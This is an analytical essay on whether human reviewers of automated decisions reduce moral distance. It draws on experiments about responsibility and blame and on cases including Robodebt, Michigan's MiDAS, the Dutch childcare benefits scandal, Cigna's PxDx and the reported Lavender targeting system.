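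The researchers divided participants into four groups. One group could choose any of the six actions. For the other three, a simulated AI system greyed out the actions it judged unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In each of the first nine videos, the right action was among those left. In the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how strongly they agreed with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

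People with only one available action felt less responsible than any other group. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had understood less about it. People with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six, so a choice between two actions was enough to preserve a sense of responsibility.

The one-action group also chose faster and more accurately, unsurprisingly, since the only action they could select was the right one. Reducing the choice from six actions to two did not improve accuracy, so in this experiment the AI system's help made people more accurate only when it left them no choice. Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require a human at all where that is the safest design.

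The one-action result may not show a moral buffer, because those participants did have less control and may have been right to feel less responsible. The other groups are more puzzling, because people who had been offered a choice felt more responsible for the final crash even though nobody could have prevented it. They may have been thinking of the earlier videos, where their choices did matter. Still, the result suggests that a deployer could make reviewers feel responsible by giving them options that change nothing. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices. A reviewer whose "hold" button doesn't stop the payment might accept blame he does not deserve.

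The one-action group felt less responsible but did not clearly hold anyone else more responsible. All the groups rated the developer's responsibility about the same, and ratings of the AI system's responsibility differed only between the one-action and six-action groups. Participants did not rate the responsibility of the company that had bought the drone, which corresponds to Ruth's agency.

The participants were lay people watching videos, no real drone crashed, and the researchers relied on self-reports. The experiment also measured responsibility for losing a drone, which is quite different from concern for a person.

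*Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) provides evidence on the other side. It used a version of the dictator game, in which players decide how much money to share with someone who has no say. Either two people or a person and a machine made each decision together. The type of partner had no detectable effect on how responsible or guilty people felt, and only a small, statistically insignificant effect on what they chose. This suggests that a reviewer who shares a decision with software may feel much as he would if he shared it with a colleague. It does not show that people feel as responsible with a machine as they would alone, because the comparison was with a human partner.

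### Taking advantage of the machine's mistakes

A reviewer might notice a bad decision and let it stand because it suits him. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *Algorithms as partners in crime*, tested this in online experiments. People who made the decisions themselves decided in much the same way whether a machine or another person was there to correct them. When a machine made the decisions and a person was there to correct them, people tended to exploit the bad decisions instead.

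This problem differs from automation bias because a reviewer who profits from a mistake can notice it and still let it stand, so better training in spotting errors would not help. It also takes less initiative than the cheating Köbis and colleagues studied, where people had to give a machine its instructions. A reviewer only has to leave the machine's decision alone. If Ruth's reviewer gets a bonus for each closed case, he might willingly accept the machine's proposal to stop a sick woman's payments, even if he would never have proposed it himself.

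Krügel and colleagues conclude that the roles should usually be reversed, with a person deciding and a machine correcting. At Ruth's agency, a caseworker would decide, and the software might warn him that he was about to stop payments to someone with multiple sclerosis without contacting her. Their results only partly support this conclusion, because they show that people behaved no differently when a machine could correct them than when a human could, but not that the machine would catch the right mistakes. The agency would also have to pay for caseworkers again, and it may have bought the software to save that money.

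Even a reviewer with nothing to gain may rely on a machine for moral judgments. In three earlier experiments, described in *Zombies in the Loop?*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2022) analysed answers from 1,593 Americans who imagined choosing between a friend and a stranger. In one scenario, they imagined being a recruiter who thought the stranger was the better applicant but felt obliged to the friend. An adviser told them either that favouring the friend was acceptable or that it was unacceptable.

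Hearing from an impartial person that it was acceptable moved people about 16 points towards the friend on a 100-point scale. Hearing it from an algorithm modelled on impartial people moved them about 13 points, and the difference between the two shifts was small enough to be due to chance. People also followed an algorithm when they knew nothing about the basis of its advice. In the last experiment, people disregarded the adviser when it was a convicted criminal but still followed it when it was an algorithm that imitated convicted criminals.

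The scenarios were imaginary, and participants spent about five minutes on them. But if reviewers behave like the participants, telling them that a program learned from years of unfair decisions may not make them resist it, even though they would distrust the officials who made those decisions.

### Who gets the blame?

Experiments on blame only partly support the idea of a crumple zone. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which people who delegated a harmful decision could escape punishment more easily if they gave it to a machine than to another person. This gives the director of Ruth's agency a reason to hand unpleasant decisions to software.

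People who decide with a machine's help may also benefit by being held less responsible for the decision. *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022), from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes research on apparently biased decisions in courts, hiring, university admissions and health care. Observers held the human decision-maker less responsible if an AI system had contributed, and advice from another person had about the same effect.

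That doesn't necessarily contradict Elish, even though the machine here reduces the blame on the person nearest to it. A reviewer can receive less blame than someone who decided alone and still receive more than his limited control deserves. Elish's claim is about the second comparison, which is harder to test because it requires judging how much blame the reviewer deserves.

*In the loop, out of sync* (2026) comes closer to testing it. In two experiments, 780 lay people read about a hospital whose AI system wrongly gave a patient low priority, and the patient died. They then rated the responsibility of the system, a nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital's board.

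In the first experiment, people assigned responsibility in almost the same way whether the nurse had to authorise each decision ("in the loop") or only watched and could step in ("on the loop"), although this distinction matters a good deal in law. Taking her out of the loop altogether had a very large effect on how responsible people thought she was, and a smaller effect on how responsible they thought the IT staff and the board were.

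The second experiment also varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing requirements for human control. When it did not, people held the IT staff and the board more responsible, but they held the nurse no less responsible. If the public judged Ruth's case the same way, evidence that the agency had bought a badly designed program would increase the blame on the managers without reducing the blame on the reviewer.

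### Is anyone responsible?

Some philosophers argue that when a learning system does harm, there may be nobody who deserves the blame. Andreas Matthias called this a responsibility gap in 2004, and Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. It runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to blame people for an outcome only if they could control it and could have foreseen it.
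2. A learning system changes with its data, so its makers and users cannot predict everything it will do.
3. For some harms, therefore, no person had enough control or foresight to deserve the blame.
4. The machine cannot deserve it either, because it is not a moral agent.

Sparrow concluded that it would be wrong to use such weapons, because fighting justly requires that someone can answer for the deaths.

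The main reply to the third step is that deployers may be unable to predict a particular mistake but still know that there will be mistakes. A man who drives with his eyes closed cannot predict whom he will hit, and nobody excuses him for that. *In the loop, out of sync* cites Köhler and colleagues, who argue that the ordinary standards of negligence and recklessness cover the vast majority of supposed gaps. On this view, the people who designed the system, bought it or decided how to use it remain answerable for the risks they took, even if none of them chose the outcome.

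The simplest version of Ruth's case, where an official wrote a rule that one missed appointment stops the payments, has no gap. Anyone could have foreseen that sick people would miss appointments. If a program had instead learned the pattern from old cases, its supplier might truthfully say that nobody knew it would treat hospital patients this way. But the agency knew that some decisions would be wrong, and it chose to stop people's money without contacting them first.

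The reply is weaker for harms that a careful deployer could not have prevented. Suppose the agency had tested its program thoroughly, phoned every claimant before stopping payments, and still harmed someone through a fault no expert had foreseen. Perhaps nobody would deserve blame. The agency would still owe the claimant her money and an explanation, because a duty to put things right does not depend on having done wrong.

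Even those who believe in responsibility gaps generally accept that meaningful human control can prevent them. But a reviewer who could neither find out about the hospital nor stop the payment had no more control or foresight than anyone else, even if having a name beside every decision makes him look like a solution. By the first step of the argument, it would be unfair to blame him. If the agency was negligent, naming him mainly draws attention away from the people who were negligent.

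### When does a reviewer narrow the distance?

A reviewer brings an agency closer to claimants when he learns facts about them that the program lacks, can act on those facts, and passes them on to people who can change the program. The Allegheny County hotline staff met the first two conditions, because they heard the callers themselves and could disagree with the score. If Ruth's reviewer only signs, he learns nothing he could pass on. If he phoned her, kept her payments going and told his manager that the rule was catching people in hospital, both he and the manager would understand her situation better.

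Making reviewers answer for their decisions can help if they have the means to decide well. Cummings describes a flight-simulation experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which participants who had to justify their strategies and results followed bad automated advice less often, missed fewer problems and performed better overall. However, a reviewer who answers only to a manager with a target for closed cases has a reason to focus on what the manager wants. He may pay more attention to Ruth if he also has to explain the decision to her.

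Cummings recommended involving as few people as possible in each decision, because people in groups tend to feel less responsible and make less effort. This counts against simply adding a second signature, since the first reviewer may rely on the second to catch mistakes, while the second assumes the first has read the file. The risk is lower if the reviewers have different jobs.

Researchers have rarely tested any of this on professionals deciding about real people. In the Allegheny study, De-Arteaga and colleagues observed professionals at work, but they measured how staff responded to wrong scores, not how responsible they felt. For *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from either a person or an AI system, to see how they would revise the score. HIIG, a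 Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, has a project on how far bank staff can change automated credit decisions and how responsible they are for the result.

None of the experiments described here tested the claim that a reviewer makes managers pay less attention to the people affected. A benefits agency could test it by introducing reviewers in a randomly chosen half of its offices. It could then compare how often managers in each half read complaints or phoned claimants, what they knew about the effects of stopping a payment, and how long people like Ruth waited to get their money back.

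## What happened in real cases where people were absent or only signed?

Five cases provide weaker evidence than a randomised trial of reviewers would, but they involve people's actual income, debts and lives. Australia's Robodebt scheme and Michigan's MiDAS program removed officials from most decisions about benefits. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials still had to review flagged cases, and doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, still had to sign denials. Anonymous Israeli officers have said they took seconds to approve targets in Gaza proposed by a program called Lavender, but the army disputes their account.

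### Robodebt

Australia sets many benefits by what a claimant earns each fortnight. Employers report earnings to the tax office for longer periods, often a whole year. From 2015 to 2019, the Department of Human Services compared its own earnings records with the tax office's to find people it might have overpaid. If the figures differed and the claimant did not explain why, the department spread the employer's total evenly over the period. It then demanded money back for any fortnight when this average exceeded what the claimant could earn and still receive the full benefit.

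Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no earnings. The department would average her $13,000 over all 26 fortnights and treat her as having earned $500 in each fortnight she was on benefit. It might then send her a large bill. Averaging is only reliable for someone who earns about the same all year.

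Officials had used the same data more carefully before. Each year, compliance officers took the 20,000 or so files most likely to involve an overpayment. They read each file, contacted the claimant and, if that didn't settle the matter, made the employer supply details. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses, described this method in its July 2023 report. The report's overview appears in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*, a Senate report, describes the same manual checks.

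Under Robodebt, claimants had to find the details themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left five years earlier, though the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Once the online system was fully running in September 2016, the department sent out 20,000 notices a week, about the number of files it used to review in a year.

Staff deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to reply online. Trials in 2015 had shown that only about 40% of people made contact. Many letters went to old addresses, and some people first heard of their debt from a debt collector. By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. It also added a 10% penalty without first establishing that the claimant had failed to report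 anything. The press reported on families who received debt notices at Christmas and on a young man's suicide.

Some employees saw what was wrong. In early 2016, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, wrote to her supervisor and an internal help desk, "We are being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists" (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). A year later she emailed the head of the department. The Canberra Times reports that she retired in mid-2017, believing the public service was callously indifferent to the people it served. Taylor had the knowledge and intentions that Sterz and colleagues ask of a reviewer, but she could not change the rule.

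Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefit policy, warned in 2014 that averaging might conflict with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same. Members of an appeals tribunal later cancelled some debts because averaging could not prove them. The Department of Human Services corrected those people's cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. In November 2019, the Federal Court declared that averaged income could not by itself establish a debt. The government then refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of $1.751 billion.

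The royal commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported on them in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). It concluded that Mark Withnell intentionally misled officials who were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that in 2017 Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. It found that the other four, including former prime minister Scott Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. It referred nobody for prosecution because it did not have enough evidence that would be admissible in a criminal court.

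Compensation is separate from the refunds. A first settlement paid about $112 million in 2022. The Federal Court approved another $475 million on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. SBS reports about 125,000 registered claimants, so the average is about $3,800. The law firm in charge expects to make the standard payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and in mid-2028 to start paying people who chose an individual assessment.

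The royal commission thought that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm, as quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. The old checks would have stopped many of the debts, because an employer's fortnightly figures would have shown that the student had earned nothing. But a person who only applied the new rule would have stopped very few. Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* lists an early "manual intervention" version of the scheme, in which staff did the work by hand but still used the tax data to raise a debt if the claimant did not reply. When the online system later failed, the department hired large numbers of temporary staff to deal with enquiries, but averaging continued.

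The department could not have both kept the old checks and met its budget. The government expected the wider package to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme, and the savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. At 20,000 files a year, compliance officers would have needed about 43 years to check the 866,857 discrepancies in the first stage. According to The Canberra Times, Karen Harfield, a former manager at the department, told the royal commission that senior staff resisted an overhaul because budget targets required more cases.

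### MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a program called MiDAS, which searched for claims in which the worker's information did not match the employer's. According to a critic quoted by Michigan Public (2015), it then issued a finding of fraud "without any human intervention". Anyone found to have committed fraud had to pay a penalty of four times the supposed overpayment, plus interest. In 2014 the agency recorded over 26,000 cases of fraud, more than five times its yearly average.

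A mismatch is weak evidence of fraud, because an employer may have made a mistake or the claimant may have misunderstood a question. A class action alleged that the state sent its questions to online accounts that claimants never checked, so they could not answer (Associated Press, 2017). In January 2017, a federal judge ordered the state to stop collecting the money until staff had reviewed each case and confirmed the finding. The agency had stopped letting the program decide cases alone in August 2015, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) records a settlement that made this change binding.

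MiDAS is unusual because the agency reviewed its old findings and published separate results for the computer's decisions and for those involving staff.

| Review | Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, partial | The program alone | more than 20,000 | 93% |
| May 2017, interim | The program, with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| August 2017, final | The program alone | 40,195 | 85% |

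The well-known 93% figure covers only some of the cases, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The final figure of 85%, from MIRS News Service (2017), covers many more. The figure for cases with staff involvement, which comes from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), was about 44%, according to the Associated Press (2017).

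The error rate was lower by almost half in cases with staff involvement. Having a person involved may explain part of that difference, but the two groups of cases were different to begin with. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) explains that the cases with staff involvement had also included contact with the claimant. A claimant who replies may give an explanation that ends the case, or may admit to having worked. Either would lower the error rate among the remaining findings, and a well-designed form might have produced the same replies without an official.

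The final review also excluded everyone who had appealed. People with strong cases may have been more likely to appeal, and if staff told claimants how to appeal, more of the staff's mistakes would be missing from the figures.

The published rates also leave out cases that staff dropped before they became findings, so Michigan's 47.5% error rate doesn't show how many false accusations staff prevented. If the program flags 1,000 people, 850 of them wrongly, and staff dismiss 700 of the wrong flags, then 150 of the remaining 300 findings are wrong, an error rate of 50%. The rate would be the same if the program flagged only 300 people, half of them wrongly, and staff approved every flag, preventing no false accusations.

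A reversal also does not always mean that the person was innocent. In 72% of the reversals in the interim review, the agency had averaged a worker's wages over a whole quarter and inferred that they had worked in weeks when they claimed benefit. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this method, and the agency then reversed such cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures. Many employers were slow to supply them, so some of those claimants may have been overpaid.

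This is nearly the same mistake as Robodebt's, but here staff took part in it. Applied to the 6,872 reversals, 72% is almost 5,000 fraud findings based on averaged wages despite some staff involvement. In another 15% of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. If officials had reached those claimants the first time, they could have prevented around a thousand false or unproven accusations.

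The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency announced $20.8 million in refunds in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Claimants later obtained a $20 million settlement for the financial damage, after waiting almost nine years, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). The school also notes that the state had wanted MiDAS to raise revenue as well as reduce fraud. Penalties were four times the overpayment, which gives an agency that needs money little reason to look for its own mistakes.

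### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents pay for private daycare and claim part of the cost back from the state. For years, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of them as fraudsters. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* describes parents who had to repay sums that sometimes reached six figures, while the authority suspended their benefits. Couples separated, families fell into poverty, and some people killed themselves.

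The authority used a risk classification model, investigated in Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), to estimate how likely each application was to be inaccurate. A civil servant had to review the applications it marked as high-risk. According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), the civil servant received no information about why the score was high.

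Amnesty, a campaigning organisation, also found that the program flagged people without Dutch nationality more often. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, an official body, reached a similar conclusion after analysing all the applications from 2014 and 2018. NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022) reports that parents of foreign descent were on average up to twice as likely to face checks or other action.

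A reviewer who sees only a high score knows he is supposed to find something. If he searches through a year of daycare invoices, he may well find a missing signature or a wrong date, as he might for many families. Suppose one application in ten contains such a mistake, whatever the parents' background. If officials check 200 foreign families and 100 Dutch ones, they will find about 20 mistakes in the first group and 10 in the second. Anyone who counts only the mistakes will think foreign families make twice as many. Amnesty describes a feedback loop of this general kind, in which the program adjusted itself through experience without meaningful human oversight and kept flagging non-Dutch parents.

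Telling officials the reason for each score might have helped. An official who read "not a Dutch citizen" could have objected that this has nothing to do with daycare invoices. But he could also have agreed with it, since Amnesty thinks the program reinforced a prejudice that the institution already had. The lack of reasons probably wasn't the whole problem, since the hotline staff in Allegheny County weren't given any either and still caught many scores that were too low.

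Even a well-informed official might not have been free to be lenient. A Dutch parliamentary inquiry reported in 2024 that all three branches of the state had become blind to people and to the law. According to BTW Media's summary, politicians had pressed for tougher enforcement, the laws gave agencies little discretion, and the courts upheld harsh results. An official who knew that a family would lose its home could still have believed that the law required him to demand the money.

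The state has also had trouble deciding whom to compensate. In June 2026, the newspaper NRC reported that the finance ministry had paid at least 20,000 parents who were not victims, despite officials' warnings. According to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), each received at least €30,000. The payments would total at least €600 million. This is NRC's account, based on seven people closely involved and on internal emails and memos, not an official finding.

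### Cigna's PxDx

The reviewers at Cigna were doctors with the training and authority to overrule the company's PxDx system, which let them reject a claim on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. ProPublica investigated the system with The Capitol Forum in 2023 and obtained internal documents showing that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 requests for payment this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied about 60,000 claims in a single month.

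At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. If the doctors had spent five minutes on each file, they would have needed 25,000 hours, or about 78 doctors working full time for the two months. Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* quotes a former Cigna doctor who told ProPublica, "We literally click and submit." The doctor said it took ten seconds to do fifty.

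Because 1.2 seconds is an average, a doctor could have read a very small number of difficult files and approved the rest in batches. The figures also don't show whether the decisions were correct, and some of the claims may have deserved rejection. These were requests for payment, so the immediate harm was an unexpected bill.

Cigna says it uses the technology to verify the standard codes that doctors put on a claim to identify a diagnosis or treatment. A doctor's careful attention would add little if PxDx did only this clerical work, but Cigna was denying the claims on medical grounds and putting a doctor's name on the denials. Becker's notes that many states require medical directors to review patients' files. A doctor who signed without reviewing the file would let an insurer appear to comply while a program did the work, a role that Crootof and colleagues call standing in.

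Two members of Cigna's health plans, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, sued the company in federal court in California in 2023, alleging that it broke state rules requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim, according to The Hospitalist. Their complaint, which repeats the figure of 1.2 seconds, remains an allegation unless a court accepts it. In May 2023, a US House committee asked Cigna for documents about PxDx, and state and federal regulators were also examining it, according to Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023).

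ProPublica's documents suggest that Cigna's reviewers had nearly everything they needed to do the job well, but lacked time and did not open patients' files. Cigna chose to run reviews this way, and the system may have saved it millions of dollars a year because patients often did not appeal.

### Lavender

Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, reported that the Israeli army had used a program to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects for assassination. The investigation appeared in the magazine +972 and relies on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Fortune (2024) said it could not verify their accounts.

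According to these officers, Lavender gave nearly everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants. At one point the list of potential targets contained as many as 37,000 people. The officers said the army knew the program was right about 90% of the time. If that means one listed person in ten was not a militant, about 3,700 people on the full list would have been marked by mistake.

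Early in the war, the army reportedly let officers adopt the lists without checking why the program had chosen someone or looking at the raw intelligence. In an extract quoted by Longreads (2024), one officer said that he spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, mostly to make sure that the target was male. He described staff as a "rubber stamp". This check can catch a woman whom the program has marked by mistake, but not a man marked because he shares a militant's name or has his old phone.

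The army rejects this account. According to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), the army says it directs strikes only at military targets and military operatives, and it denies "outright" any policy of killing tens of thousands of people. The Conversation reports that the army also says analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the definitions in international law. The army says the system helps analysts manage intelligence and does not decide whom to attack.

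A rule that analysts must examine every target does not show how long they actually spend on each one. Amazon's statement that managers reviewed its drivers before dismissal left the same uncertainty. But the officers who spoke to +972 may have generalised from their own units or from the first weeks of the war. If the army's account is right, the analysts were doing the kind of work that could make their involvement meaningful, but by the officers' account, the human in the loop for each strike knew almost nothing about the person being targeted.

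*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, suggests that, if the reports are accurate, automation bias, fatigue and pressure to approve many targets probably explain such brief checks. The officers also described a permissive policy on casualties. Under such a policy, an officer who spent an hour confirming that a man was a militant could still have ordered a strike that killed the man's neighbours.

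### Would a human in the loop have prevented the harm?

These five cases became known because they went badly or someone alleged that they had. An official who stops a bad decision rarely attracts an inquiry, so the cases cannot show how often reviewers succeed. They are more useful for examining what a reviewer would have needed in each.

| Case | Main kinds of distance | What the reviewer lacked | What else drove the harm |
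|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Bureaucratic: one formula for everybody, set from above. Temporal: demands about jobs from years before | Authority to depart from averaging | An unlawful rule and a savings target |
| MiDAS | Bureaucratic: the agency treated a mismatch as fraud | Many cases had no reviewer. In others, staff lacked weekly wages or the claimant's explanation | Averaging, and a wish to raise revenue |
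| Dutch childcare benefits | Cultural: suspicion of foreign parents. Bureaucratic: strict enforcement | The reason for a high score | Harsh laws and political pressure |
| PxDx, as reported | Bureaucratic: doctors handled patients in batches | Time and an open file | The cost of doctors' time |
| Lavender, as reported | Physical, and bureaucratic through pressure to approve targets | Time and the underlying intelligence | A permissive policy on casualties |

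Bureaucratic distance appears in every row, partly because the cases chosen involve large organisations. Physical distance matters much less, since a Cigna doctor could reject a claim without reading it no matter how near the patient lived.

Requiring a signature would probably have changed little in any of the five cases. The Dutch authority and Cigna already had people who reviewed or signed decisions, as did the Israeli army according to both accounts, and Michigan's staff signed thousands of findings based on averaged wages. It therefore matters more whether the harm would have continued if the reviewers had been given what they lacked.

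A reviewer with enough time would probably have helped Cigna's patients most. An insurer may refuse to pay for treatment that is not medically necessary, and a doctor who reads the file can often tell whether it is. Careful review would have cost Cigna money, but no one would have had to break a rule.

In Michigan, officials could have prevented some false findings by telephoning claimants, and many more if the agency had also stopped averaging wages. An explanation for each score might have protected some Dutch families from being selected because of their nationality, but those officials still selected would have faced the same laws. If the reports about Lavender are true, longer checks might have saved people the program had wrongly marked, but done much less for people living near a correctly identified target.

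Robodebt is the clearest case of an unlawful rule that would have done harm whether or not a person was involved. An official with the old powers to question employers could have prevented most of the harm, but only by refusing to do what the scheme required. Taylor came close to refusing, but it had no effect. Before the scheme began, the government had already counted the money it would save on officials like her.

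Moral distance explains Robodebt's design better than it explains why the scheme continued. The royal commission was struck by how little thought officials had given to the scheme's effects on claimants, and nobody had consulted the organisations that worked with claimants. By January 2017, however, the newspapers were full of claimants' stories. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) counts 220,439 reviews under the online system before 2017 and 928,751 under the next two versions. About four-fifths of these reviews therefore came after ministers and senior officials could easily have learned what the scheme was doing to people, and some of them defended it on television and radio.

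## What else could bring decision-makers closer to those affected?

Before sending Robodebt bills, the department needed to hear from the people who would receive them, and its leaders needed a reason to act on what they heard. Requiring another official to approve each debt would not have prevented the harm. Several measures aim to meet these needs without requiring a person to approve every case. They reduce different kinds of moral distance, and researchers have tested few of them on real decisions.

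### Notice, reasons and a hearing

The cheapest measure is a letter to the person affected. In April, Ruth Calder's agency could write that it plans to stop her payments in June because she missed her reassessment, and ask whether she had a reason. Ruth could then tell the agency about the hospital stay, which never got into her file. Such a letter reduces bureaucratic distance because it bypasses the chain of contractors and records in which that fact was lost.

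The letter has to reach Ruth, though. Michigan allegedly put its questions in online accounts that claimants never opened, and Australia deliberately left a telephone number out of its letters. An agency that wanted answers would phone the people who didn't reply, starting with those who have a serious illness on file. It would also give a reason that Ruth can respond to, such as "you did not attend on 12 March" rather than "your score was 87".

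A hearing goes further, because Ruth can explain herself to someone who may ask questions. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court ruled that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it ends their payments. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it held that a hearing for people on disability benefits could come after their payments stopped. It reasoned in part that disability decisions usually rest on doctors' written reports, to which a conversation would add little. That reasoning fits Ruth's case badly, because the agency is stopping her payments over an absence that no medical report explains.

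Asking further questions has exposed mistakes in real cases. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) retells the story of an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error emerged only because one person took the trouble to look into it. A single story can't show how often this happens, but it shows the kind of error a hearing is good at finding, where the person affected has information the program lacks.

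If Ruth's payments stop anyway, she needs to be able to appeal to someone who can restart them, unlike the Amazon drivers who got their refusals from "SYAM". But appeals can also add errors. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* describes a hypothetical school grading system in which the parents who object are mostly wealthy and their children deserved their low marks. If some of these objections succeed, they replace correct grades with wrong ones.

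The same could happen with benefits. Suppose an agency stops 1,000 people's payments, 200 of them wrongly. Of the 800 it stopped rightly, one in ten appeals and a fifth of those win, which makes 16 new errors. If 30% of the wrongly stopped also appeal and nine in ten win, the appeals correct 54 errors, and the system is clearly worth having. But if the wrongly stopped are so ill or discouraged that only 5% appeal, it corrects nine errors and creates 16. (That may still be worth it, since the two kinds of error are not equally bad.)

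Psyche concludes that a review should cover the tool's overall performance as well as single cases. Reviewing single cases was not enough in Robodebt, because the department corrected the debts that tribunals cancelled but did not change its method. An appeals officer at Ruth's agency could bring managers closer to claimants if she could require them to explain, for example, why people with multiple sclerosis keep winning their appeals. Without that power, her decisions would help only the people whose appeals she hears.

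### What do the people affected want?

Hearings and appeals are based on the assumption that people want to deal with a person. They often do, but they seem to want something fairly specific from that person.

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied how people would feel about a city using AI to detect illegal holiday lets, as Amsterdam had proposed. They first interviewed 21 people who rent out property to holidaymakers. Nearly all wanted to know which rule they had supposedly broken and what the proof was. One objected that a small flat and a complaint from a neighbour did not prove anything.

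The researchers then gave 223 people online a description of such a system. In some versions, the AI decided whether to send the owner a warning. In others, it flagged the address and a civil servant evaluated the case and decided. Participants thought the civil servant and AI together were more able, benevolent and honest than the AI alone. Perceived honesty did not clearly differ between AI that applied rules and AI that calculated a probability.

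The benevolence ratings are this experiment's closest measure of moral distance, because they concern whether the decision-maker cares about the person affected. On a scale from −3 to +3, the AI alone averaged −1.68 and the civil servant with AI −0.49. Involving a person therefore raised the ratings a good deal, but participants still did not think the decision-maker cared about the owner's interests. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that this may be because people cannot choose to deal with a different city government, or because a warning letter seemed harsh.

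Benevolence also did not predict whether people thought the process was fair, once ability and honesty were taken into account. People may call a process fair if the official is competent and honest, even if they don't expect the official to care about them. If so, an agency could make its decisions seem fair while leaving moral distance much as it was.

Two earlier experiments found no difference between full automation and a person working with AI. Yurrita and colleagues think this may be because the person in those experiments mostly supervised the machine, whereas the civil servant in their own study made each final decision.

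The public may not notice when a person has only a small role in a decision. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, asked 1,598 Americans to rate the fairness of decisions about where police should search people for weapons, which pupils a school should admit and where refugees should live. Each participant read about one of four arrangements.

| Who decides | Average fairness, from 1 to 7 |
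|---|---|
| An official who always analyses the case as well as consulting the algorithm | 5.20 |
| An official without an algorithm | 4.89 |
| An official who usually relies on the algorithm and only sometimes analyses the case | 4.84 |
| The algorithm alone, with no override | 4.64 |

The differences are small, and every arrangement scored above the midpoint. Participants liked the top arrangement largely because they expected it to be the most accurate. Their dislike of the algorithm deciding alone remained when the researchers controlled for expected accuracy, so it had another source.

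The two middle scores are statistically indistinguishable. An official who usually goes along with the algorithm seemed as fair to these participants as one who did all the work himself. This is worrying because an agency that cared only about public acceptance could let its reviewers skip most of the files and lose little of that acceptance.

Two laboratory experiments in early 2020 tried to separate people's desire for a human decision-maker from their desire for discretion. Students worked in pairs, moving sliders on a computer to earn money. The computer randomly doubled one partner's earnings, and the pair's total was then divided between them. Other students had already voted on a rule for dividing the money, such as equal shares or payment by merit, and a lottery had picked one of their votes. The workers did not know which rule had been picked, but they could pay ten cents to choose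 who would apply it.

In the first experiment, workers could pay for either a computer that had to follow the rule or a person who could switch to a different rule after seeing what each partner had earned. Of 60 workers, 55% paid for the person and 18% for the computer, and the rest had no preference. In the second, the person could still switch but would lose their entire fee by doing so, which in practice bound them to the rule. Only 14% of 58 workers paid for the person and 19% for the computer, while 67% had no preference.

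Like the history of Robodebt, this suggests that a clerk who can only apply the formula is not much better for claimants than a program that does the same. But the students who had discretion rarely used it. Only four of the 20 deciders who could switch for free did so, and all four went back to the rule they had originally voted for. Perhaps the workers hoped for mercy that few people offer. The workers were also students at a technical university with a few euros at stake, and people who depend on a benefit might value a human decision-maker for other reasons.

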